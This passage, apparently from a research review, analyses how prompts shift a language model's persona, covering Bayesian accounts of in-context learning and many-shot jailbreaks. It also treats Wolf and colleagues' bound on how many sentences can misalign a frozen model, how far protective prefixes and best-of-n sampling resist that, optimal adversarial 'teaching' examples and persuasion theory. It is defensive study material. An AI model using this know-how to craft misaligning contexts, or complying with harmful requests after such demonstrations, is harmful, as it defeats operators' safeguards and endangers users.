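Large public models did much worse on the swapping puzzle. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 0.18 in the implied probability, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's error was 0.50, too high for it to discriminate usefully. The comparison is rough because the models had not trained on the puzzle, and Dalal and colleagues had to estimate their probabilities from the five most likely tokens or from 20 samples. Still, all the models moved in the right direction as evidence accumulated. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) consider the posterior description exact only for an idealised transformer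 with unlimited data and capacity.

### Different posteriors can give the same answers

Even a perfect match between predictions would not show what a model has inferred. Suppose a model gives a callous answer to 30% of questions when each question starts a new conversation. It may assign a 30% posterior probability to a character who is always callous, or it may be certain of a character who is callous 30% of the time. Asking ten questions in each conversation would distinguish these possibilities. In the first case, about 30% of conversations will be callous throughout. In the second, about 97% will contain at least one callous answer, and hardly any will contain ten. Bigelow and colleagues measured answers to single questions, as did Berczi and colleagues in their main experiment, so their curves are compatible with either possibility.

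*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) estimates a network's posterior by having it continue a prompt at length many times. Each completed sequence is summarised by a single quantity, such as the share of ones, and the spread of that quantity across continuations approximates the posterior. Starting from an empty prompt gives the prior. For a small network trained on coin flips, both closely matched the correct answer. The method depends on the network staying coherent while it reads its own output, which the martingale test examines, and so far it has been used on synthetic tasks.

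The shape of the learning curve also doesn't show whether the model is doing Bayesian inference, because Arora and colleagues (2024) found that formulas with no Bayesian derivation fit the effect of added demonstrations about as well as a Bayesian one.

### Does a model believe what its character says?

The best behavioural evidence that models infer characters is that the effects spread, as when the Hitler facts changed answers on unrelated subjects. The internal evidence includes the author types in Andreas's toy network, Bigelow and colleagues' steering vectors, and the "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default character. These findings show that networks contain something related to persona that affects their output, but not that it behaves like a probability.

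Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model playing a character also represents the character's claims as true, such as when a model playing Darwin asserts that light travels through an invisible ether. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to separate 800 true statements from 800 false ones. They then compared false statements that the character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

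When a system prompt or a list of biographical facts set up the character, the beliefs of the period scored slightly higher on the probe than the matched falsehoods, but both scored well below the true statements. The model was asserting things that its activations still represented as false. The average for the biographical facts includes several obscure characters that the model never adopted.

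Training sometimes went further. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. Role-play training used 300 answers in character. Character training was based on a written description of the character and included introspective self-descriptions. The third kind used bad medical advice, which makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. On the probe scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. For the challenge, the experimenters attributed a false claim to the model and replied that many experts disagree.

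| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different statements from the other rows, and its probe shift covers only those that deny or endorse historical atrocities. Role-play and character training can be compared more directly because both rows use the beliefs of the same historical characters. Models with role-play training often gave up a false claim when challenged but kept speaking in character.

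A probe may pick up how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this, and found only a modest correlation (0.21) between a statement's probe score and the model's willingness to defend it. Still, both the probe results and the model's behaviour suggest that context changes who is speaking much more than what the model treats as fact. That is compatible with persona selection, since a model can portray Darwin's errors without losing its knowledge of modern physics. A harmful character set up through context can therefore presumably still draw on all the model's accurate knowledge.

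### Demonstrations as a form of training

A rival account describes demonstrations as temporary training. Training adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent, and earlier work had shown that a simplified attention mechanism can carry out the same procedure on the examples in its context. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, applied this idea to many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the context with harmful questions and compliant answers before making the real request. They built a map of activations from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, then tracked where one fixed harmful request fell on it. After one demonstration, the request lay among the harmful ones. It moved progressively closer to the harmless ones after two, four and eight demonstrations, and lay among them after 16. This happened in both small models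 they mapped.

Their explanation is that reading N demonstrations changes the activations roughly as a small training step on those demonstrations would:

change in activations ≈ −(η/N) · Σ (effect of the weights on the activations) × (gradient of the loss on demonstration i)

Here η is the step size. The derivation keeps only first-order terms and assumes a small step. As written, it also averages over the demonstrations, so the effect grows with their number only if η grows too. The ordered drift is consistent with this account, but the same drift would appear if the model represented a posterior along some direction and that posterior rose with each demonstration.

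The two accounts could differ in when the slowing begins. In the simplest version of gradient descent, with a single log-odds to adjust, each step is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. Steps would stay nearly full-sized while the persona is improbable and shrink only once it becomes likely. In Bigelow and colleagues' law, the discount starts with the second demonstration.

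Even if context acts like temporary training, the model could still be inferring a persona, since Marks and colleagues interpret real post-training as a choice among characters. Gradient descent may describe how the persona changes.

### Manipulation without a change of character

The demonstrations may have turned the model into a character who helps with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues' map also allows a reading that involves no persona, in which the demonstrations led the ordinary Assistant to treat this request as harmless. Asking the model about unrelated subjects would help distinguish the two, because if the character has changed, its other traits should show in those answers too, as they did with the Hitler facts.

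Some older failures are also easier to explain without a persona. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks of models such as GPT-4 to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is that safety training can conflict with other goals the model has learned, such as following instructions closely, and a request can exploit that conflict. The second is that safety training may not cover everything the model can do, so the model understands a request in an unusual encoding but does not refuse it as it would in plain English. The models in that study are long out of date, but any system that learns to refuse from a limited set of examples could have either weakness.

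The persona account becomes impossible to test if a defender says that any model that complies has, by definition, become a character who complies. Minder and colleagues more usefully reserve "persona" for traits that carry over from one situation to another. By that definition, a model that answers an encoded request but otherwise behaves as usual has not changed persona.

Deception can also work without changing the persona. If a forged document convinces an assistant that a folder holds only duplicates, even a careful and honest assistant may delete the only copy of a file. The context has changed its view of the situation but not its character. Persuasion theory still applies because the sender is changing a belief, but the relevant prior is the one about the folder, so making the Assistant persona more robust would not help.

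### What an approximate description can support

Small errors in estimating the evidence per demonstration have little effect on the predicted crossover. If each demonstration in the one-in-a-million example carried 10% more or less evidence than estimated, the crossover would come at 13 or 16 demonstrations instead of 14. The curve's slow start and steep middle have been measured, as has the advantage of distinctive examples over typical ones, so a tester should expect them whether the cause is Bayesian inference or something like training.

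Small errors in the same direction are more serious, because they add up. If every item moved the log-odds 0.1 nats further than it should, 50 items would produce an excess of 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 150. A guarantee derived from exact Bayesian updating therefore needs a margin that grows with the length of the context. That margin has to come from measurements on the model in question, which should include examples and orderings chosen to mislead the model, since random ones tend to understate the error.

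## How much context is enough if the model takes it at face value?

Suppose a model updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and reads every sentence in its context as if nobody had chosen it. Economists would call it a naive receiver. This is the easiest case for someone who wants to change the model's character. Wolf and colleagues calculated how much text the change takes for the two-component mixture, and found that the required length grows only with the logarithm of the persona's improbability.

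### A length that guarantees the change

Wolf and colleagues suppose that every sentence has a score for some trait, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They define a model's behaviour in a given context as the average score of the next sentence it would write. They assume that the average score of the mixture's ill-behaved component never rises above some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. They also assume that this component stays distinguishable from the rest of the mixture by more than β nats per sentence on average, however much it has already written.

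If both conditions hold, there is a context of

(1/β) · (log 1/p + log 1/δ + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + δ. The closeness term δ sets how nearly the model's behaviour has to match the ill-behaved component's.

If log 1/p is 20, the persona's prior weight is about two in a billion. With 10 nats per sentence and a δ of 0.01, the formula gives (20 + 4.6 + 1.4) / 10, or 2.6 sentences, which rounds up to three. The log-odds start at −20 and rise by 10 with each sentence, so the posterior is 0.005% after one sentence, 50% after two and 99.995% after three. The one-in-a-million persona of the running example needs 20 demonstrations by the same formula, at one nat per demonstration.

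The context length needed grows with the logarithm of the persona's rarity, but it is inversely proportional to β. Making the persona a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats to the evidence required, less than the 10 nats one sentence provides, while halving β doubles the length.

### The proof in outline

Let the ill-behaved component write n sentences. Each one favours that component by more than β nats on average, so the whole text favours it by more than nβ on average. At least one text must do as well as the average. Give that text to the model, and the weight left on the well-behaved component is at most (1/p) · e^(−nβ). Scores run from −1 to +1, so replacing one component with the other changes the average score by at most 2. Therefore

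gap between the model's score and the ill-behaved component's ≤ 2 · (1/p) · e^(−nβ)

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula with log 2 in place of log 4, so the published version is slightly looser than necessary.

This argument shows only that a suitable text exists. A second version covers text drawn at random from the ill-behaved component, but it requires a limit on how much the evidence varies. Suppose the variance of the total evidence is at most σ² per sentence and the acceptable probability of failure is f. The guaranteed length is then the larger of twice the earlier formula and 4σ²/(β²f). If σ is 0.35 times β and f is 10%, the worked case needs six sentences instead of three.

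The result still holds under the discounting described earlier. It would fail if the evidence from the nth sentence shrank much faster than 1/n, because the total evidence would then have a finite limit, and no amount of context could produce a rare enough persona.

### Protective text, conversations and repeated sampling

Operators often start the context with text meant to keep the model well-behaved. Wolf and colleagues treat this prefix as written by the well-behaved component, with each sentence favouring that component by at most β′ nats on average. Later text has to cancel this evidence before it can shift the model toward bad behaviour. A prefix of L sentences therefore raises the length of later text guaranteed to be enough by about (β′/β) · L, plus an allowance for chance variation and one clearly bad sentence to separate the components.

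In a conversation, the model's own replies have the same effect. If a persona starts with a probability of two in a billion, the Assistant will almost certainly write the first reply, and a refusal then becomes evidence for the Assistant. The cancelling described earlier holds only on average, and nearly every individual conversation lowers the persona's posterior a little. The guarantee holds only if the user supplies enough text to outweigh everything the model has written.

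Another defence is best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one that a scoring function rates best-behaved. A bad reply gets through only if every draw comes from the ill-behaved component. For that to be likely, the posterior probability of the ill-behaved persona must be much closer to 1. Each extra nat of evidence shrinks the remaining gap by a factor of about 2.7, so the extra evidence needed again grows as a logarithm, this time of n.

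The table shows these results for the worked case, where β′/β = 1.5 and σ/β = 0.35. Results that involve a chance of failure use 10%.

| Defence | Addition to the guaranteed length | Sentences added to the original 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Protective prefix of ten sentences | (β′/β)·L + (σ/β)·√(L/f) + 1 | 19.5 |
| Five model replies of three sentences each | the same terms for each reply, with a larger allowance for chance | 49 |
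| Best of 1,000 replies | (log 1,000)/β | 0.7 |

The first two figures are large partly because the proof allows for bad luck at every step. Texts of those lengths are enough, but shorter ones might be too. The last figure is more informative because it shows how little a thousandfold increase in sampling helps, even with a scoring function that never makes a mistake.

### Estimates from Llama 2

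Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. The stand-in for the well-behaved component was Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model, and the stand-in for the ill-behaved component was a copy of it trained on statements that a disagreeable person would endorse. They compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the copy's text and estimated β at about 20 nats per sentence, β′ at 30 and σ² at 50. Across this trait and one political attitude, their estimates of β ranged from 5 to 20 and those of log 1/p from 18 to 30.

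The researchers then gave the original model longer and longer passages written by a disagreeable copy, and measured how far its predictions were from the copy's. In theory, this distance starts near log 1/p and falls by β with each sentence until it is almost zero. The measured distance fell roughly in a straight line over the first three sentences, which put the crossover at about three sentences. The researchers also classified the model's replies by hand, and these changed at a similar length. All the replies were still agreeable after one sentence, and then the agreeable share dropped along a reversed S-curve. A protective prefix delayed the drop by about one sentence.

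The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates describe the copies rather than the original. How much a copy's predictions differ from the original's depends on how hard the copy is trained, whereas p is supposed to be a fixed property of the original.

The layout of the text also mattered. Wolf and colleagues trained two kinds of copy on the same statements, arranged differently. Disagreeable content was evidently not enough by itself, because the original model gave way to text from the second copy but stayed agreeable while reading text from the first. That is why they could use the original as the well-behaved component when they estimated β. If the first copy had been a true component of the original with any appreciable weight, that weight would have grown with every sentence.

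Wolf and colleagues also ran the test on the pre-trained version of Llama 2, which had not been through safety training. It produced disagreeable replies after a single sentence, yet its estimated β was only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour both rarer and more distinguishable, which would cancel out part of the protection. For illustration, if training lowered p from one in a hundred to two in a billion and raised β from 2 to 10, the crossover would fall from 2.3 sentences to 2, even though the persona had become about five million times rarer. The two models also read text in different layouts, which makes them harder to compare.

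### What the theorem assumes

In slides for the 2024 conference where the work appeared, Wolf and colleagues conclude that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned" by a long enough prompt. Their summary of the paper applies this to any behaviour with a non-zero probability. A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so that would cover every behaviour, but the theorem itself covers much less.

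Suppose a toy model writes the harmless sentence A 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it writes the harmful sentence C if its context is empty and the harmless sentence B if it is not. C has a positive probability, but no context raises it above 20%. The model can also be split into two perfectly distinguishable parts, one that always writes A and one that never does. This is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the theorem requires the ill-behaved component to stay bad after every possible context, and the part that writes C behaves well whenever the context contains any text. A character who is rude when insulted and polite otherwise would not meet this requirement either.

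The theorem does not apply to a model that ignores its context and writes a bad sentence 1% of the time, because such a model is not a mixture of characters. Its bad sentences are always possible and easy to tell from good ones, but no context makes them more frequent. If a mixture contains an always-bad component with weight p, a run of n bad sentences has a probability of at least p, however long the run. In the model that ignores its context, the probability is 0.01ⁿ, or one in 10²⁰ for a run of ten. The theorem therefore depends on bad behaviour coming from a persistently bad character rather than from occasional lapses. The earlier test of asking ten questions in each conversation would help to tell the two apart. A real model may also attend to some sentences and ignore others, and only those it attends to count towards the total.

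The speaker can also change midway through a text, as in a novel with dialogue. Suppose the persona has a 20% chance of giving way to the Assistant after each sentence. Even if the persona certainly wrote the last sentence, it has only an 80% chance of writing the next one and an 11% chance of writing all of the next ten. The guarantee fails because the component no longer stays bad, but a model with an 80% chance of misbehaving in its next sentence is still unsafe.

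Switching also weakens protective text, because old evidence against the persona loses weight just as old evidence for it does. In a strict mixture, lengthening a protective prefix can lower the persona's log-odds without limit. But if the Assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of giving way to the persona at each sentence, the log-odds before the next sentence cannot fall below −13.8, however long the prefix is.

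### What is left of the impossibility

Given its assumptions, the theorem is nearly a restatement of Bayes' rule. If a persistently bad character has some weight, and evidence for that character never runs out, then enough evidence will make the character probable. The theorem is still useful because it shows which quantities a defender would need to change.

Lowering the persona's prior weight gives little protection unless training can reduce it to zero. Wolf and colleagues note that a cap on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail. But at 10 nats per sentence, keeping the crossover beyond a 1,000-sentence limit would require log 1/p to exceed 10,000, which is a prior weight with more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. At 0.01 nats per sentence, a prior weight of one in 22,000 would be enough. How much evidence the context can supply therefore matters far more than the prior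 weight. Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that act on the model while it runs, such as activation steering, because their theorem covers only models left unchanged after training.

A defender also cannot treat the formula as a safe limit, because it is based on how much evidence an average sentence from the ill-behaved component provides. A writer who picks the strongest sentences may need fewer.

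### Choosing evidence as a teacher would

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose the best evidence for a Bayesian learner. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) starts with a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, with white items below it and black items above. If the learner sees n random items, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If it can choose which items to ask about, each answer can halve the interval that could contain the threshold. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs to show the learner only two items, one just below it and one just above.

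The teacher in Zhu's framework chooses a set of examples D to minimise

−log P(target | D) + effort(D)

The first term is small when the learner's posterior favours the target. The second is the effort of preparing and delivering the examples, often a fixed amount for each. Zhu had in mind both classroom teaching and attacks that plant misleading training data, and the mathematics is the same for both.

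One of Zhu's cases is almost the persona problem. The learner has to choose between two bell curves centred at −¼ and +¼, starting from even odds, and the teacher wants it to choose the left one. With the variance Zhu uses, an example at position x favours the left curve by −x nats, so examples further to the left are stronger evidence. If the teacher may go no further than −d, and each example costs c, the best lesson is to show −d repeatedly, (1/d) · log(d/c − 1) times. If the learner instead starts with log-odds of −L against the target, the same calculation gives

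n = (1/d) · [L + log(d/c − 1)]

This has the same form as the length in the theorem, with d in place of β and L in place of log 1/p. In the running example, d is 1 and L is 13.8. If each demonstration carries a penalty of 0.05, the teacher should stop after 17, when the posterior is 96%, because the gain from an eighteenth would be smaller than the penalty.

The best teaching examples are often unrepresentative. Suppose a learner believes that a quantity averages 0, gives that belief the weight of one observation, and needs to learn that the average is 10. Five examples averaging 10 would bring its estimate only to 8.3, so the teacher has to overshoot to offset the prior. Five examples averaging 12 would bring the estimate to exactly 10. Five copies of 12 would work as well as any other five examples with that average, although identical values should look odd to anyone who knows that the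 quantity varies. Zhu's learner does not notice because it assumes that the examples are a random sample.

Zhu works through a fuller case with three possible outcomes whose true shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The learner's prior leans heavily the other way, as if it had already seen the outcomes six, three and one times. With no penalty for using more examples, Zhu's algorithm outweighs the prior with more than 3,200 of them in almost exactly the true proportions. With an effort penalty of 0.3 per example, it picks ten, with none of the first outcome, two of the second and eight of the third. This set scores 2.65 on the combined measure of loss and effort, where lower is better. Ten examples in the true proportions score 4.51, and random samples of ten average 4.97. For personas, this suggests that the most efficient text would be a caricature of the character, which fits the earlier finding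 that the most distinctive statements work better than random ones.

A teacher may also do best to give no examples if the learner's prior is so narrow that the small change in belief isn't worth the effort. Zhu's calculations all require the teacher to know the learner's prior and how the learner weighs each example, which Zhu acknowledges is a strong assumption. An outsider knows neither for a commercial language model, but could estimate both by testing the model.

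It matters just as much that the learner doesn't know a teacher chose the examples. If it knew that a helpful teacher had chosen them, one example exactly at the threshold would be enough, because the learner could work out why the teacher had picked it. Knowing that the teacher was unhelpful would make the learner harder to persuade.

### Optimising a prompt through the posterior

Baker and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a search method for transformers. Their concern is testing. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so one that brings out bad behaviour may go unnoticed. They give each possible continuation a score U and look for the prompt z with the highest average score, J(z). If the model is an exact mixture over hidden processes, then

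J(z) = Σ P(process | z) · (average of U when that process continues z)

A good prompt therefore makes high-scoring processes probable. The method, Posterior Prefix Tuning, searches for such a prompt in the space of beliefs instead of testing strings one by one.

They tested it on small transformers that read and write only zeros and ones. One had learned from flips of coins with random biases, and the other from sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends on the current one. The method first has the network write 5,000 sequences of 2,000 symbols from an empty context and uses their frequencies as samples of the network's prior, as Aswadi and colleagues did. It then adjusts the symbol frequencies of a random prompt to shift weight towards high-scoring processes, and converts the best frequencies into a prompt. The network runs only in the first step, and the same 5,000 sequences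 can be used for any number of targets.

The baseline was a standard search that uses the network's gradients to suggest changes to single symbols, tries them and keeps the best. All the targets were harmless. The prompt had to make the network's next four symbols resemble the output of a chosen process, contain a given share of ones, or form balanced brackets, with zero as the opening bracket and one as the closing. The table compares the baseline's results with those of the stronger version of Posterior Prefix Tuning, which calculates average scores exactly.

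| Target | Network | Prompts of 6 symbols | Prompts of 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble a chosen process | Coins | Tie at the optimum | Tie |
| Resemble a chosen process | Dependent symbols | Posterior method | Posterior method |
| Given share of ones | Coins | Both near the optimum | Baseline |
| Given share of ones | Dependent symbols | Posterior method | Roughly a tie |
| Balanced brackets | Coins | Posterior method reaches the optimum | Tie |
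| Balanced brackets | Dependent symbols | Posterior method reaches the optimum | Baseline, by a wide margin |

There were only 64 possible prompts of six symbols, so Baker and colleagues could rank them all. When the goal was to resemble a chosen process and the symbols depended on one another, the posterior method usually found one of the best three prompts, while the baseline's average rank was between 5 and 16.

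The posterior method's largest failure was on brackets with 50-symbol prompts, where its prompts produced balanced brackets about 2% of the time, compared with 61% for the baseline's. The method probably found the right process but ended the prompt in the wrong place. If a prompt of alternating opening and closing brackets ends on a closing bracket, an ideal predictor for these sequences continues with balanced brackets more than 90% of the time. If it ends on an opening bracket, the most likely next symbol is a closing one, and the rate falls to about 2%. Similarly, the last line of a persona's context should affect the reply even if the character is already established.

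The failure on shares of ones seems to come from a shortcut in the method. It weights each coin by the average probability of a family of random prompts, and that average either rises or falls steadily with the coin's bias. The method can therefore favour coins that nearly always land the same way, but it cannot single out a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, which an actual prompt with 60% ones does easily.

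Baker and colleagues describe related work which found that intuitive prompts often fall short of the theoretical optimum, even for networks this simple, and that the optimum depends on the training data in unintuitive ways. One would expect this from Zhu's overshooting. Extending the method to a language model would be much harder. Real models fit the posterior description only loosely, and the method's first step infers a process from the frequencies of two symbols, while nobody has an equally simple way to infer a character from a page of text.

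## What limit does persuasion theory set on a sender?

In the calculations so far, the receiver takes its evidence at face value. Economists more often assume a sophisticated receiver, which knows how the sender chose the evidence and allows for that choice. A sender can still benefit from choosing what such a receiver sees, but only up to a limit that depends on the receiver's starting belief and on how sure the receiver must be before it acts.

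### A prosecutor and a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model with a courtroom example. A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and economists call this unknown fact the state. The prosecutor and the judge both start with a 30% probability of guilt, their common prior. The judge wants the correct verdict, and so convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

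The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. In the model, an investigation is a signal, meaning a rule that sets the probability of each result for a guilty defendant and for an innocent one. Under the commitment assumption, the prosecutor chooses the signal openly and must report the result truthfully.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can do better with a biased investigation that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A "guilty" report then means a 50% probability of guilt, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise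 convictions.

No other investigation gets the prosecutor as many convictions. If an investigation sometimes cleared a guilty defendant, the prosecutor would lose a conviction that the judge would have been willing to make. If a "guilty" report left the judge more than 50% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could have a few more innocent defendants reported as guilty and still get everyone in that group convicted. Under the best investigation, the judge is therefore certain of innocence when acquitting and indifferent between the verdicts when convicting.

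The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. Following the reports also gives 70 right verdicts, because the judge convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones.

### Beliefs have to average out

The ceiling of 60% follows from the averaging property behind the martingale test. A rational receiver's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to its prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayes plausibility. In the example, the judge ends up at 50% in six cases out of ten and at 0% in the other four:

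0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it, and a formula gives that signal:

P(result | state) = P(state | result) × P(result) / P(state)

For an innocent defendant and a "guilty" report, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any claim with prior p and any receiver that acts once its posterior reaches t, provided p is below t. Posteriors cannot be negative, so the cases that reach t contribute at least t times their probability to the average. The average is p, and therefore

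P(posterior reaches t) ≤ p/t

A sender can reach this ceiling with a signal that always supports the claim when it is true, and supports it with probability p(1 − t) / [t(1 − p)] when it is false. No signal can persuade the receiver of a false claim with a higher probability than that.

| Prior p | Threshold t | Highest chance of reaching t | Highest chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
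| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 9.1% |
| One in a million | 50% | Two in a million | One in a million |

Raising the judge's threshold from 50% to 90% lowers the overall ceiling by a little under half and reduces wrongful convictions to about a ninth of their previous level. A receiver that acts on a slight suspicion is easier to persuade, as the fourth row shows.

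The last row has the same prior and threshold as the running example, in which fourteen demonstrations always brought the persona past even odds, but it differs in what the receiver knows about the demonstrations. If the sender would supply the same fourteen whatever the truth, they give a sophisticated receiver no evidence, because they are equally probable either way, while the face-value calculation counts them as 14 nats of evidence.

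The overall ceiling is a probability calculated from the receiver's prior, so the actual frequency can exceed it if that prior is wrong. Suppose 60% of defendants are guilty but the judge still believes 30% are. The same investigation would then lead the judge to convict all 60 guilty defendants in every hundred and 17 of the 40 innocent ones, or 77% in total. An innocent defendant's chance of conviction would still be at most 43%, because that ceiling depends on the judge's prior and on the judge knowing how the investigation works, but not on how many defendants are guilty.

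### Reading the ceiling off a graph

For problems with more than two possible actions, Kamenica and Gentzkow plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. A string stretched over the top of this graph would follow its concave envelope, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the graph. The envelope's height at the prior is the sender's best average payoff, and the points where it touches the graph on either side of the prior give the beliefs that the best signal produces.

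The prosecutor's graph is a step, with a payoff of 0 at beliefs below 50% and 1 at 50% or above. The string rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at 50%, then stays level. At a prior of 30%, its height is 0.6. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) point out that the prosecutor gains from persuasion at any prior below 50%, but not above it, since the judge then convicts by default.

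The gain comes entirely from the step in the judge's response to belief. A judge who convicted at random, with probability equal to their current belief in guilt, would convict 30% of defendants on average under any investigation, because extra convictions after strong evidence would offset those lost after weak evidence. A strict mixture of personas also responds in proportion to its belief. If it also allowed for how the sender chose the evidence, no choice of context could raise its average rate of persona behaviour above p.

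All of this assumes that receivers understand how the information arises and respond to it rationally. Kamenica (2019), in a survey of the field, calls them standard decision makers. Receivers who cannot put a single probability on each message may be easier to exploit. *A Concavification Approach to Ambiguous Persuasion* (2021) builds on an earlier finding that a sender can exceed the Bayesian ceiling with deliberately ambiguous signals. In that model, both sides judge each option by its worst plausible outcome.

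### What happens without commitment

Commitment is a strong assumption, but it has real-world counterparts. American law obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, and schools set their grading policies before they know how students will do.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender need not report everything. If the prosecutor can withhold a result but not forge one, and the judge knows which tests the prosecutor ran, the possible outcomes are the same as before, because the judge can treat silence as a sign of an unfavourable result. Kamenica and Gentzkow further prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than commitment does. This limit therefore also applies to senders who can lie, as long as the receiver is Bayesian and understands their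 strategy.

A sender who can lie freely may do much worse than one who can't. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that can be sent without penalty and that nobody can check. Suppose the prosecutor privately learns whether the defendant is guilty and then tells the judge "guilty" or "innocent". If the word "guilty" led to convictions, the prosecutor would say it every time. The judge knows this, ignores the message and acquits everyone.

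*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) covers the general case of senders who want the same thing whatever the truth is. Every message such a sender uses must bring the same payoff, or the sender would switch to a better one. A sender with commitment can join any two points on the graph with a straight line and achieve the average payoff anywhere along it, but without commitment the line has to be flat. The best achievable payoff then follows the quasiconcave envelope, the lowest curve above the graph that never dips between two higher points.

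The prosecutor's step has no such dip, so its quasiconcave envelope is the step itself, and the payoff at a prior of 30% is zero. This also follows from Bayes plausibility. The judge's beliefs must average 30%, so at least one message leaves the judge below 50% and doesn't lead to a conviction. Since all messages must yield the same payoff, no message leads to a conviction.

A sender with several acceptable outcomes can still have some influence. In one of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gains 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 if the lawmaker passes the first, and nothing if neither passes. The lawmaker needs to be 75% sure that a reform is good before passing it. If the lawmaker always followed the think tank's advice, the think tank would always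 recommend the second reform.

The think tank can solve this by making its self-serving advice less informative. It recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is bad. This leaves the lawmaker 75% sure that the reform is good, and therefore indifferent, and the lawmaker passes it only half the time. Both recommendations are then worth 1 to the think tank on average, so it has no reason to lie. With commitment, it could have averaged 1.67. Similarly, a shop that wants to make a sale but doesn't care which product it sells can credibly tell a customer which one is best.

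### Partial commitment

Many real senders fall between full commitment and cheap talk. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) consider a sender who commissions a study and, with some probability, can influence the report. They find that raising this probability can help the receiver and can make the sender's payoff drop suddenly.

The courtroom example has such a drop. Suppose the prosecutor gets to rewrite the report with probability x, and the judge knows x but cannot tell which reports are genuine. Given the chance, the prosecutor will always change the report to "guilty". For a "guilty" report to leave the judge at least 50% sure of guilt, no more than three in seven innocent defendants may receive one, whether from rewriting or from a biased investigation. As x rises toward 3/7, the prosecutor can compensate by commissioning a more accurate investigation,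 and the conviction rate stays at 60%. Once x passes 3/7, rewriting alone gives too many innocent defendants a "guilty" report. Even a perfect investigation would then fail to persuade the judge, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to zero.

A neutral go-between wouldn't restore the prosecutor's influence. In a doctoral thesis, Corrao (2024) studied mediators who hear from the sender and decide what to pass on. Mediation achieves the full commitment payoff only where cheap talk already does, because mediation must leave no correlation between the sender's payoff and the receiver's belief. In the courtroom, the judge convicts only when the believed probability of guilt is at least 50%, but the average belief is 30%, so any convictions would create such a correlation.

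### Testing until the answer comes out right

So far the prosecutor has designed a single investigation and accepted its result. Suppose instead that the prosecutor can order small tests one at a time, see each result, and stop as soon as the results favour conviction.

This trick works on ordinary significance tests. A researcher who keeps collecting data and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level will eventually get one, even if there is no real effect, which statisticians call "reasoning to a foregone conclusion."

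It fails against a Bayesian judge who sees every result. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a martingale that is never negative, such as a posterior, ever reaches a given higher value is at most its starting value divided by that value. The judge's posterior starts at p, so its chance of ever reaching t is at most p/t, however many tests there are and whatever rule the prosecutor uses to stop. To see why, suppose the prosecutor stops the first time the posterior reaches t. A martingale stays level on average, and stopping it this way does not change its average, so the final posteriors still average p. Since none of them is negative, at most a fraction p/t of them can be t or higher.

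Suppose each test points to guilt 60% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 40% of the time if not. A result that points to guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, and one that points to innocence divides them by 1.5. The judge starts at odds of 3 to 7, so the prosecutor needs three more results for guilt than for innocence to get a conviction. A prosecutor who keeps testing will eventually reach that lead if the defendant is guilty, and will reach it in (2/3)³ of cases, or 30%, if the defendant is innocent. Overall, the judge convicts 51% of defendants.

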